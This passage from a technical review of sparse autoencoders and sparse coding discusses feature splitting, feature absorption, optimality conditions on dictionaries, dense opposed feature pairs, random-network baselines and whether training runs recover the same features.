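On RAVEL, changing BeFOND's features altered the intended attribute more often than changing BatchTopK's did (0.800 against 0.719) and disturbed other attributes less. At least some features found by iterative inference therefore affect the output in ways that match their meaning, which partly addresses the worry that strong inference finds features the model cannot use. The benchmark covers only selected attributes, so other features in the dictionary may still have no role in the model.

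Iterative inference alone does not explain BeFOND's success. The model in the table's last row also refines a code for every input, but it learns its dictionary with Adam, the optimiser common in SAE training, and it scored below all the one-pass SAEs listed. The two iterative models differ in both inference and dictionary learning, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered more. BeFOND's lead shrinks when the classifier can use five features instead of one, and its repeated inference steps require more compute.

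## Properties that the objective imposes on features

Iterative solvers and stronger encoders reduce errors in the codes, but even a perfect encoder with the best possible dictionary would only minimise the training objective. The features that minimise it are not necessarily the concepts a network uses. Several oddities of SAE features follow from the objective alone, so classical sparse coding would produce them too.

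### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer and compared their features. One group of features responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 atoms had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Feature splitting thus increases with dictionary size, and the features become more specific.

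The split into three base64 features reflected distinctions that matter for prediction. One feature responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature also predicted that the next token would not be a digit, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

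Related features had similar directions, but the refinement did not form a neat tree, because features in one dictionary could both split and merge to give the features in the next. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, choosing the right number of atoms would matter less than it seems.

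### Feature absorption

Feature splitting is harmless if the specific features are easy to find and together cover the broad concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more troublesome case, in which a feature appears to track a broad concept but does not activate on some instances of it.

"A is for Absorption" tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. It trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, and looked for the SAE feature most similar to each probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. In one of them, at layer 3, a feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature specific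 to "short" fired instead.

The feature for "short" had absorbed the main "starts with S" feature, and its atom contained a little of the S direction. The atom's cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its coefficient on "short" was about five times the main feature's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the atom, removing the rest had no significant effect.

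To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature, at least slightly similar to the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders they trained on other models. The rate was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, because the measure misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later token.

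Changing the sparsity did not solve the problem. Features from very sparse SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those from less sparse SAEs caught more words but fired wrongly more often. No SAE feature matched the linear probes on average.

### Why the penalty favours absorption

Let p and c be two directions of length one at right angles, with c present only when p is. For example, p could stand for "starts with S" and c for whatever else identifies the word "short". The possible inputs are then 0, p and p + c. Two dictionaries of two atoms reconstruct all of them perfectly:

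| Dictionary | L1 norm for p | L1 norm for p + c | Active atoms for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The second dictionary has a lower L1 penalty whenever c occurs, and its parent feature is inactive on exactly those inputs. This is the same as the earlier example of the right, up and diagonal arrows, except that the diagonal is now learned from the data. The number of active atoms falls even further, from 2 to 1, so the L0 penalty of a JumpReLU SAE also favours absorption.

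Gradient descent can reach the second dictionary without crossing a barrier. Let the child's atom be c + δp, rescaled to length one, where δ rises from 0 to 1. The exact code for p + c then has coefficients 1 − δ for the parent and √(1 + δ²) for the child. Their sum, the L1 norm, falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the atoms' length, so the L1 norm in their proof falls from 2 to 1, partly because of the scaling loophole.

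A better encoder would not prevent absorption, because a one-pass encoder can compute the absorbed code exactly by subtracting the child feature's direction from the parent feature's encoder weights. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an L1 autoencoder trained on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the parent's atom was still correct, but the encoder set its activation to zero whenever the child was present.

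Absorption can also be partial. In a second experiment, the parent's strength varied while the child's stayed at 1. A single mixed atom cannot adjust the two strengths separately, so the parent feature supplied a correction:

| True parent | True child | Coefficient of parent feature | Coefficient of child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
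| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The effect does not require a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without the parent in 5 per cent of its occurrences, the parent's coefficient was still only 0.67 when both were present. The L1 objective itself explains part of this reduction. Tilting the child's atom towards the parent's reduces the L1 penalty when both are present, but adds error when the child appears alone, because the parent's coefficient would have to be negative to cancel the tilt. With λ = 0.01 and the parent's atom held fixed, the best tilt is about δ = 0.17. This lowers the parent's coefficient to about 0.82 when both are present, compared with 0.99 when the parent is alone.

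An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that its concept is absent. Someone monitoring a model for deception, for instance, could miss a case because a more specific feature activated instead. The reconstruction still contains the information. In the example, the mixed atom has a coefficient of 1.41 and a dot product of 0.71 with p, so it supplies the full unit of p. The sum of zⱼ(dⱼ·p) over all atoms measures how much of the parent's direction the reconstruction contains, although atoms that overlap with p for unrelated reasons also add to the total. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is another way to check for the concept. Chanin and colleagues also suggest looking for features whose encoder and decoder directions differ, though absorption is not the only possible cause.

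### A condition on optimal features

Dorrell (2026) generalises this argument by examining which sets of features can be a local minimum of the sparse coding objective, whatever process produced the data. The analysis covers sparse coding with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes, atoms of length one and a learned offset, and it assumes perfect inference.

Take a feature d and let z̄ⱼ be the average coefficient of feature j over all the data. The ratio zⱼ/z̄ⱼ is then feature j's activity relative to its average. Let θⱼ be the angle between the atoms of d and j. At any local minimum, the point

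(1 − cos θ₁, 1 − cos θ₂, …, 1 − cos θₘ)

must lie in the convex hull of the points (z₁/z̄₁, …, zₘ/z̄ₘ) for the inputs on which d is silent. The convex hull of a set of points is the region they enclose, and it contains all their weighted averages.

If the atoms are orthogonal, every target value except d's own is 1. The condition is then that the inputs on which d is inactive can be weighted so that every other feature has its usual average activity. For atoms whose directions are similar to d's, the target is below the average, and for atoms whose directions are opposed to d's, it is up to twice the average.

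A strict hierarchy fails this test. Suppose that "dog" is active on 25 per cent of inputs and "labrador" on 5 per cent, always together with "dog". When "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is always zero, so any weighted average of its activity over those inputs is also zero. The condition requires a positive average unless cos θ is 1, which would make the two atoms identical. Dorrell therefore concludes that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is.

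Absorption fixes the failure. The first feature now means "dog but not labrador" and is active on 20 per cent of inputs, while the second covers labradors and has a cosine of 0.71 with the first. When the first is inactive, the relative activity of the second is either 0 or 20. When the second is inactive, the relative activity of the first is either 0 or 5. In both cases, the target of 0.29 lies between the two values.

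Splitting is another way to satisfy the condition, by giving every breed its own feature and dropping "dog". The features are then mutually exclusive. If feature j has frequency qⱼ and a fixed strength when active, and all the features are sometimes silent together, the condition for feature d becomes

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θⱼ) ≤ 1, summed over the other features

Mutually exclusive features at right angles always satisfy the stability condition, because their frequencies add up to less than 1. If mutually exclusive features are each inactive at least half the time, they satisfy it whatever the angles between their atoms. Features that are not mutually exclusive can also be stable, as long as the others can still cover their full range when one is off.

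The objective therefore produces splitting from a hierarchy, so splitting does not show that the network lacks the broader concept. Suppose that a network represents each dog as p + cⱼ, where p is shared by all dogs and cⱼ is specific to the breed, and that these vectors have equal length and are all at right angles. A large enough dictionary would have one atom for each breed, along p + cⱼ. Any two of these atoms have a cosine of 0.5, and the average of ten of them has a cosine of 0.95 with p. The atoms still contain the shared direction, but no feature is dedicated to it. Similar atoms do not prove that the network has a broader concept either, since specific concepts can overlap without the network using what they share. A probe for the broad concept, or an experiment that changes the shared direction, would be a better test.

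### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a public L1 autoencoder with 24,576 atoms, trained on activations from GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 8. The test text came from OpenWebText, the same collection of web pages used in training. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Including rarer features raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

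This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Two features fail the pairwise test mainly if one never fires without the other, and a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for them to pass. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, partial absorption occurred even though the child sometimes fired without the parent. Dorrell also tested features jointly, in sets of up to 100, and found no violations on ordinary English text, but this search covered only 25 target features.

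Dorrell did find violations when applying the same autoencoder to unfamiliar activations, so the test can detect them. There were 146 violating pairs on activations from layer 4, 22 on layer 6, and none on layers 7 and 9. English Wikipedia gave no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature responds to French words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires so widely that a feature for words like "as" fires only when the French-word feature is also active. On OpenWebText, the grammatical features in such pairs almost always fire without the foreign-word feature. A feature's relations to other features, and so its apparent meaning, can change when the text differs from the training data.

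A separate measurement supports applying the theory to trained autoencoders. In an exact L1 code, the dot product of an active atom with the residual equals λ. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, λ is about 2.32, calculated from the training settings. The measured dot product was 2.38 for the median feature, and between 2.07 and 2.70 for 90 per cent of features.

Dorrell states several limits of the theory. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it without being optimal. The paper derives it for sparse coding with free codes and tests it only on pairs and small subsets of features. A one-pass encoder, or a TopK or JumpReLU design, adds its own constraints.

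### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

A dictionary cannot represent every concept, and a second condition limits which ones can remain in the residual. Suppose the residual contains a concept with direction u and strength s, where s has mean zero and variance σ². Then, for every feature d, −d·u must lie between the smallest and largest values of λs/σ² on inputs where d is inactive.

A concept can therefore stay in the residual if it varies widely while each feature is inactive. A larger λ widens the permitted range, so more can be left unexplained. A special case of an existing feature is harder to leave in the residual. If the dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", every input with an unexplained labrador component also activates "dog". As with other correlated features, the dictionary update then pulls the "dog" atom towards "labrador", even if the two directions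 were at right angles. A learned atom for a broad concept can thus contain traces of specific concepts that did not fit in the dictionary.

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the residuals met this condition on web text and on Wikipedia in all three languages. On code, a few features that fired mostly on whitespace violated it. This suggests that code contains structure around indentation that the dictionary could usefully have represented.

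### Dense features in opposed pairs

SAE training rewards sparsity, yet some features fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates these dense features or they reflect something dense in the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features either.

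Sun and colleagues found that most features that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens belonged to a pair with nearly opposite directions. They multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder weights by that of their decoder weights. The product is close to 1 when both similarities are close to −1, and it exceeded 0.9 for most of these features. Such a pair can represent a single variable that takes either sign.

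Dorrell shows why the objective leads to such pairs. When data vary along only one line and λ is small, the cost is roughly λ times the total distance of the points from the learned offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an offset of 0 gives an L1 norm of 10 with one atom. Moving the offset to the median, 2, reduces the norm to 6 but requires a second atom for the values below 2. If more than half of the values sit at the minimum, as in 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is the minimum and one atom is enough. Further atoms never help in one dimension, even if some values form a separate cluster.

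The dense direction is a property of the network, but it is split into two features because the codes must be non-negative. This explains why a member of a dense pair rarely fires on more than half of the tokens. It also matches a result that Dorrell cites from Sun and colleagues, that the pairs disappear when the activation function allows negative coefficients. A reader who interprets one member alone may mistake half of a variable for a separate concept.

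Many dense features had identifiable roles. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others raised the probability of all tokens beginning with a given letter. One pair affected how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were.

The meaning of some pairs in the middle layers seemed to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such a direction, its output often shifted towards the meaning the feature had in that passage. A language model acting as judge found the direction of the shift unclear in about 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it compared the output with examples from the same passage, but in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other passages. Such a feature may not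 have the single fixed meaning that descriptions of features usually assume.

### Ever wider dictionaries

Dorrell's theory also predicts that, with unlimited atoms, splitting leads to a best solution that uses at most one atom per input. If an input uses two atoms with different directions, a single atom pointing straight from the offset to that input gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 norm, by the triangle inequality.

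Inputs can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the offset. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible objective has one atom for each ray that contains an input farther than λ from the offset. Inputs closer than λ get a code of zero. The opposed pairs are the one-dimensional case, since any point on a line divides it into two rays. In a two-dimensional test with cross-shaped data, Dorrell gave the model 30 atoms and it used four.

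Under an L1 penalty, a dictionary with unlimited atoms has one feature per ray of data, which casts doubt on the conjecture that an ideal set of features exists. These features would match the network's concepts only if each input contained a single concept. When inputs combine many concepts in many proportions, almost every input has its own ray, so the dictionary becomes a list of examples.

Current dictionaries are far from that limit. Even the largest dictionary in Bricken et al. had about 61,000 activation vectors per atom, so its atoms still had to be shared among many inputs. But the limit shows that the objective does not itself set a level of detail. The width of the dictionary partly determines whether the features are "mathematics", "topology" or something narrower, and a lower objective at a greater width is not evidence that the narrower features are the right ones.

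### Fragmented visual concepts

The objective sums a separate loss for each activation vector and has no term that links the code of one vector to that of another. Under the Laplace reading, this amounts to assuming that the codes are independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences for vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. SAE features for a concept such as grass often have holes inside the region they should cover, or several atoms split the region.

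With a fixed encoder and dictionary, shuffling the patches of an image does not change the objective, so the objective is no lower when a feature covers one connected region than when it covers the same number of scattered patches. The activations do have spatial structure. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image, and nearby patches were more similar than distant ones at every depth measured.

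Mencattini and colleagues write each patch's code as the sum of a smooth part and a local part. Their Spatial-SAE penalises differences between neighbouring patches' smooth parts and similarity between their local parts. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its features matched concepts and regions better for all four SAE designs tested, but reconstruction was worse, mainly for fine spatial detail.

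The synthetic data came from a model with the same smooth and local parts, which favours the method. Its encoder also sees neighbouring patches, so the new penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The independence assumption fails to discourage fragments, but does not by itself push an SAE towards them. Mencattini and colleagues name another possible cause, that fragments may reconstruct the activations better than whole concepts at a fixed sparsity. Absorption could also leave gaps in a feature, if a more specific atom takes over part of an object. Whatever the cause, when an SAE feature is missing from some patches of an object, the vision model may still represent those patches in the same way as the rest.

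### Features of untrained networks

If the objective and the data shape features so strongly, an SAE might find plausible features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on several randomised versions of it. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without keeping the learned token embeddings. Another was the model before any training.

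Automated interpretability scores for 100 features from each SAE were about the same for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with larger models. A control in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector scored near chance, so the score is not high for every input.

One explanation for Heap and colleagues' results is that the text is already sparse and a random network preserves that sparsity. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a combination of new directions with the same sparse code z. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text even if the network computed nothing useful. Another explanation is that the random network makes the data sparser, as random networks with non-linear layers seemed to do for some data in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their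 results.

The features of trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which is consistent with their representing more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find something learned in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing learned there.

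Other results limit the finding further. Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap for small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that sparsity and meaning go together in text because words for specific concepts are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Tests that change a feature and observe the effect are also harder to explain away, because a random network has no sensible output to change.

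Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed either the encoder weights or the atoms at random values and trained the rest. A third version trained the atoms too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

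Movable atoms could still learn a great deal, despite their random starting directions. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas the typical cosine between two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.02. Fully fixed atoms or encoders are therefore the stricter control. Korznikov and colleagues found that these fixed versions also scored well on interpretability, which supports Heap and colleagues' warning that a feature can be easy to describe even if the network didn't learn it.

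## Whether the same data yield the same features

Random baselines test whether a feature reflects anything that the network learned. Another test is to train an autoencoder twice on the same activations and compare the results. Agreement between the runs bears on the first two of these questions, but cannot settle the last:

1. Do the dictionary and the input determine the code?
2. Do the data determine the dictionary?
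3. Do the dictionary and the codes match what the network uses?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the first property code-level identifiability and the second dictionary identifiability.

### When a dictionary allows several codes

With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), L1 minimisation gave the wrong code for x = (1, 1) in the earlier example, using atoms 1 and 3 although atoms 1 and 2 had produced x. If coefficients can have either sign, a third code also reproduces x with two active atoms:

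| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0, 1.25) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, −0.33, 1.67) | 2 | 2 |

A limit of two active atoms gives no reason to prefer any of these codes. Minimizing the L1 norm selects one, but a unique L1 code can still be wrong, even with the true dictionary and a perfect solver.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) relies on the spark condition, which holds if two different codes with at most k non-zeros never produce the same x. This requires every set of 2k atoms to be linearly independent, meaning no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Three atoms in a plane can satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. An autoencoder with 40 active features needs every set of 80 atoms to be independent, which is possible with 768-dimensional vectors.

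The spark condition ensures only that no two sufficiently sparse codes produce exactly the same x. Two very different sparse codes may still produce nearly the same x, which matters when reconstruction is imperfect. Restricted isometry, a stronger condition from compressed sensing, limits these near matches too.

### Proofs that data determine a dictionary

No dataset can determine the order of the atoms or, if coefficients can have either sign, the signs of the atoms. Identifiability results therefore hold only up to these changes in order and sign.

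The simplest case of Hillar and Sommer's theorem has one active atom per input. Suppose that D has m atoms, no two parallel, and that the data contain a multiple of each. If another dictionary with m atoms also reproduces every input with a single atom, it must have an atom along each of the m directions. Those are all of its atoms, so it is the same as D up to order and scale.

When k atoms are active, the inputs that share a set of atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace instead of on a line. With enough inputs from each set, any other dictionary must reproduce the same subspaces. The intersections of these subspaces give the individual atoms. For example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along atom 1. Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 random inputs from every possible set of k atoms are enough if D satisfies the spark condition, even if the other dictionary does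 not.

For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, this comes to about 10⁹⁸ inputs. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof requires every combination of 40 features to occur, and no collection of text can contain them all.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied the L1 version of the problem and needed far less data. They minimised the total L1 norm of the codes, requiring exact reconstruction and atoms of length one. In their random model, each coefficient is non-zero with a fixed probability and then follows a Gaussian distribution. They proved that the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if its atoms are close enough to perpendicular to one another and the number of inputs is at least a constant times m·log m, where m is the number of atoms. For 4,096 atoms, m·log m is about 34,000.

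That result covers only dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, and it does not exclude other local minima. In simulations with two atoms in two dimensions, Gribonval and Schnass usually found no other local minima when the data were sparse or the atoms were nearly orthogonal, but they left the general question open.

Little of this carries over directly to sparse autoencoders. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers any method that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k atoms per input, so it would apply to a TopK autoencoder that did so on suitable data, but real autoencoders leave an error. Gribonval and Schnass's theorem excludes overcomplete dictionaries. Dorrell used their technique to derive the condition on optimal features described earlier, but that condition does not determine a unique dictionary.

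Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training TopK autoencoders favours the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, because TopK fixes the number of active atoms and the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. They add a "round-trip property", meaning that the encoder returns the code z when its input is Dz. This property implies the spark condition. But by the amortisation gap theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, no one-pass encoder can have it for every sparse code when atoms outnumber dimensions, so it could hold at most for the combinations that occur in the data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues therefore identify what would make TopK features consistent, but do not prove that training achieves it.

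### Training runs that differ only in the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured consistency by training two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

The comparison paired features one-to-one across runs to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42 per cent of features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Comparing each feature with its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same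 share.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no match in any other. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1.

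The overlap fell with more atoms and with a higher k, and rose with longer training. Absorption gets worse with longer training, so Paulo and Belrose doubt it is the main cause of the differences. They attribute the differences to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local minima.

They also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Similar features in two of those autoencoders are therefore weaker evidence of shared structure in the model than they would be if the seeds were independent.

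Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on the layer 8 residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. They then paired the atoms of two runs and averaged the absolute cosine similarities, which gave about 0.80 for TopK. The average was 0.96 for the most frequent group of features and 0.51 for the rarest. Similar atoms also had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for the most similar atoms and 1.7 for the least similar.

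An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80 per cent of features are shared. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or 60 per cent of pairs could match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the shared fraction would be 100 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

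Studies disagree about which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard L1 autoencoder, whereas Paulo and Belrose found larger overlaps for L1 and gated autoencoders than for TopK on GPT-2. Neither result establishes a general ranking, because the studies used different models, layers and measures. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise consistency, and their L1 autoencoder had many rarely active features, which lowered its average.

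Song and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. TopK's atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for the standard autoencoder. But in 8 dimensions, the best match among 16 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.68, so the 0.63 is no evidence that the standard autoencoder recovered any of the true features.

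### A theory of near-identical runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, examines the codes as well as the dictionaries. It calls an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give almost the same atoms and almost the same codes, up to order and sign.

Their impossibility theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same input activates the same atoms. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder with at most k active atoms has an alternative that is also continuous, uses at most k atoms and reconstructs the data within the same error limit, but activates different atoms on some inputs.

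The proof constructs such a dictionary. For k = 2, one example has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If coefficients can have either sign, the first two atoms can reproduce any point in the plane, and so can the last two. The input (1, 1) can be coded as (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75).

The theorem proves less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, theory shows that sparse autoencoders are highly unstable, but the proof concerns one specially constructed dictionary, whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and does not show that training produces such dictionaries. The theorem also has no L1 penalty. Adding one would break the tie between the two codes for (1, 1) in favour of the second, whose L1 norm is 1.49 rather than 2.

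Nelson and colleagues then give conditions under which codes and dictionaries are stable. Ordinary restricted isometry concerns every set of 2k atoms, but their approximate version covers only combinations that occur. If S is the set of atoms active on either of two independent inputs, the restricted isometry inequality, with a constant δ, has to hold only for codes that use atoms in S. To estimate how well a dictionary meets this condition, they add up the squared dot products between different atoms in S, counting each pair twice, and divide by the number of atoms. The result is zero for perpendicular atoms and 2 × (0 + 0.36 + 0.64)/3, or about 0.67, for the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

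This measure is an average, so a low value is encouraging but does not establish the condition. For example, if two of 80 atoms are identical, different codes produce the same x and no δ below 1 satisfies the condition, yet the duplicate adds only 0.025 to the measure.

The main theorem applies to two autoencoders that both meet the approximate condition and have a small enough error on almost every input. The data must also be varied enough. For each atom, some pair of inputs must have that atom and no other in common, and the coefficients must vary in all k directions. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument:

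1. The inputs that share a set of k active atoms lie close to a flat k-dimensional patch.
2. Because both autoencoders reconstruct these inputs well, the second must have a patch in nearly the same position.
3. Two patches that share one atom meet along that atom's direction. The corresponding patches in the second autoencoder must meet along nearly the same direction, which identifies the matching atom.
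4. Once the atoms match, the codes must match as well, because the approximate condition prevents different codes from giving similar reconstructions.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the argument in the proof language Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak and replaced it. The computer-checked proof covers the matching of patches, atoms and codes, but not the step that derives suitable batches of inputs from the new assumption.

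The theorem requires a very small error. With k = 40, inputs of length one and the best possible δ of zero, the constants in the proof limit the error vector to a length of about 0.007. The lowest mean squared error in the Pythia experiments was 0.148, which corresponds to a length of about 0.38. The theorem therefore does not guarantee stability for these autoencoders, though it explains why accurate reconstruction and well-separated atoms should help.

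### Results on artificial data and Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK autoencoder in three stages, each of which keeps the earlier changes:

- AbsTopK allows negative coefficients, so a feature and its opposite can share an atom.
- iSAE, short for identifiable SAE, adds a penalty on the overlap measure described above.
- iSAE-ME replaces the one-pass encoder with five rounds of z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b)), starting from zero. As in LISTA, training learns the matrix S, which lets features influence one another.

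They trained each version with several seeds. The artificial data combined random directions from a dictionary of 4,096 in 768 dimensions. The real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, also in 768 dimensions, and the autoencoders had 4,096 atoms and k = 40. In the table, atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between paired atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

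| Design | Artificial: squared error | Artificial: atom similarity | Artificial: code overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

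On the artificial data, the multistep encoder made the runs almost identical. With the one-pass AbsTopK encoder, the atoms of two runs had a similarity of 0.935, but their codes overlapped by only 0.487. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that refits all active coefficients after each choice, raised the overlap to 0.914 with the same dictionaries, so the one-pass encoder caused most of the disagreement between the codes. The comparison with plain TopK is less fair, because the true coefficients could be negative and a non-negative code needs two atoms for each such feature.

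The multistep encoder had the opposite effect on Pythia, where it gave the lowest reconstruction error but less stable atoms and codes than plain TopK. Plain AbsTopK was the most stable. Its code overlap of 0.631 means that two runs shared about 31 of the 40 active features, compared with about 23 for TopK and 22 for the multistep version. The multistep encoder also gave lower error and less stable codes on the vision model DINOv2.

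Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty is optimisation, since the more flexible encoder can represent better codes. Another possible explanation is that real activations have no single sparse decomposition, so a stronger encoder finds more ways to reduce the error. Their experiments do not separate these explanations. None of their variants improved on TopK in both reconstruction and stability on Pythia.

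The solver did not improve stability on Pythia either. With AbsTopK dictionaries, the codes from orthogonal matching pursuit overlapped by 0.398, compared with 0.631 for the encoders' codes. The overlap penalty separated the atoms better, which made the coding problem less ambiguous, as the theory predicts, and raised the solver's figure to 0.472. But it lowered the encoders' figure to 0.526.

### Recovery when features are very rare

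Showing that runs agree is easier than showing that they recover the true features, which requires assumptions about how the data arose. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of true features with independent, non-negative strengths. Its autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and has no biases or L1 penalty.

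They prove that the true features minimise the loss as the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If the dictionary has exactly as many atoms as there are features, this solution is also unique up to order. In this limit, almost every non-zero input contains only one feature, as in the simplest case of Hillar and Sommer's theorem.

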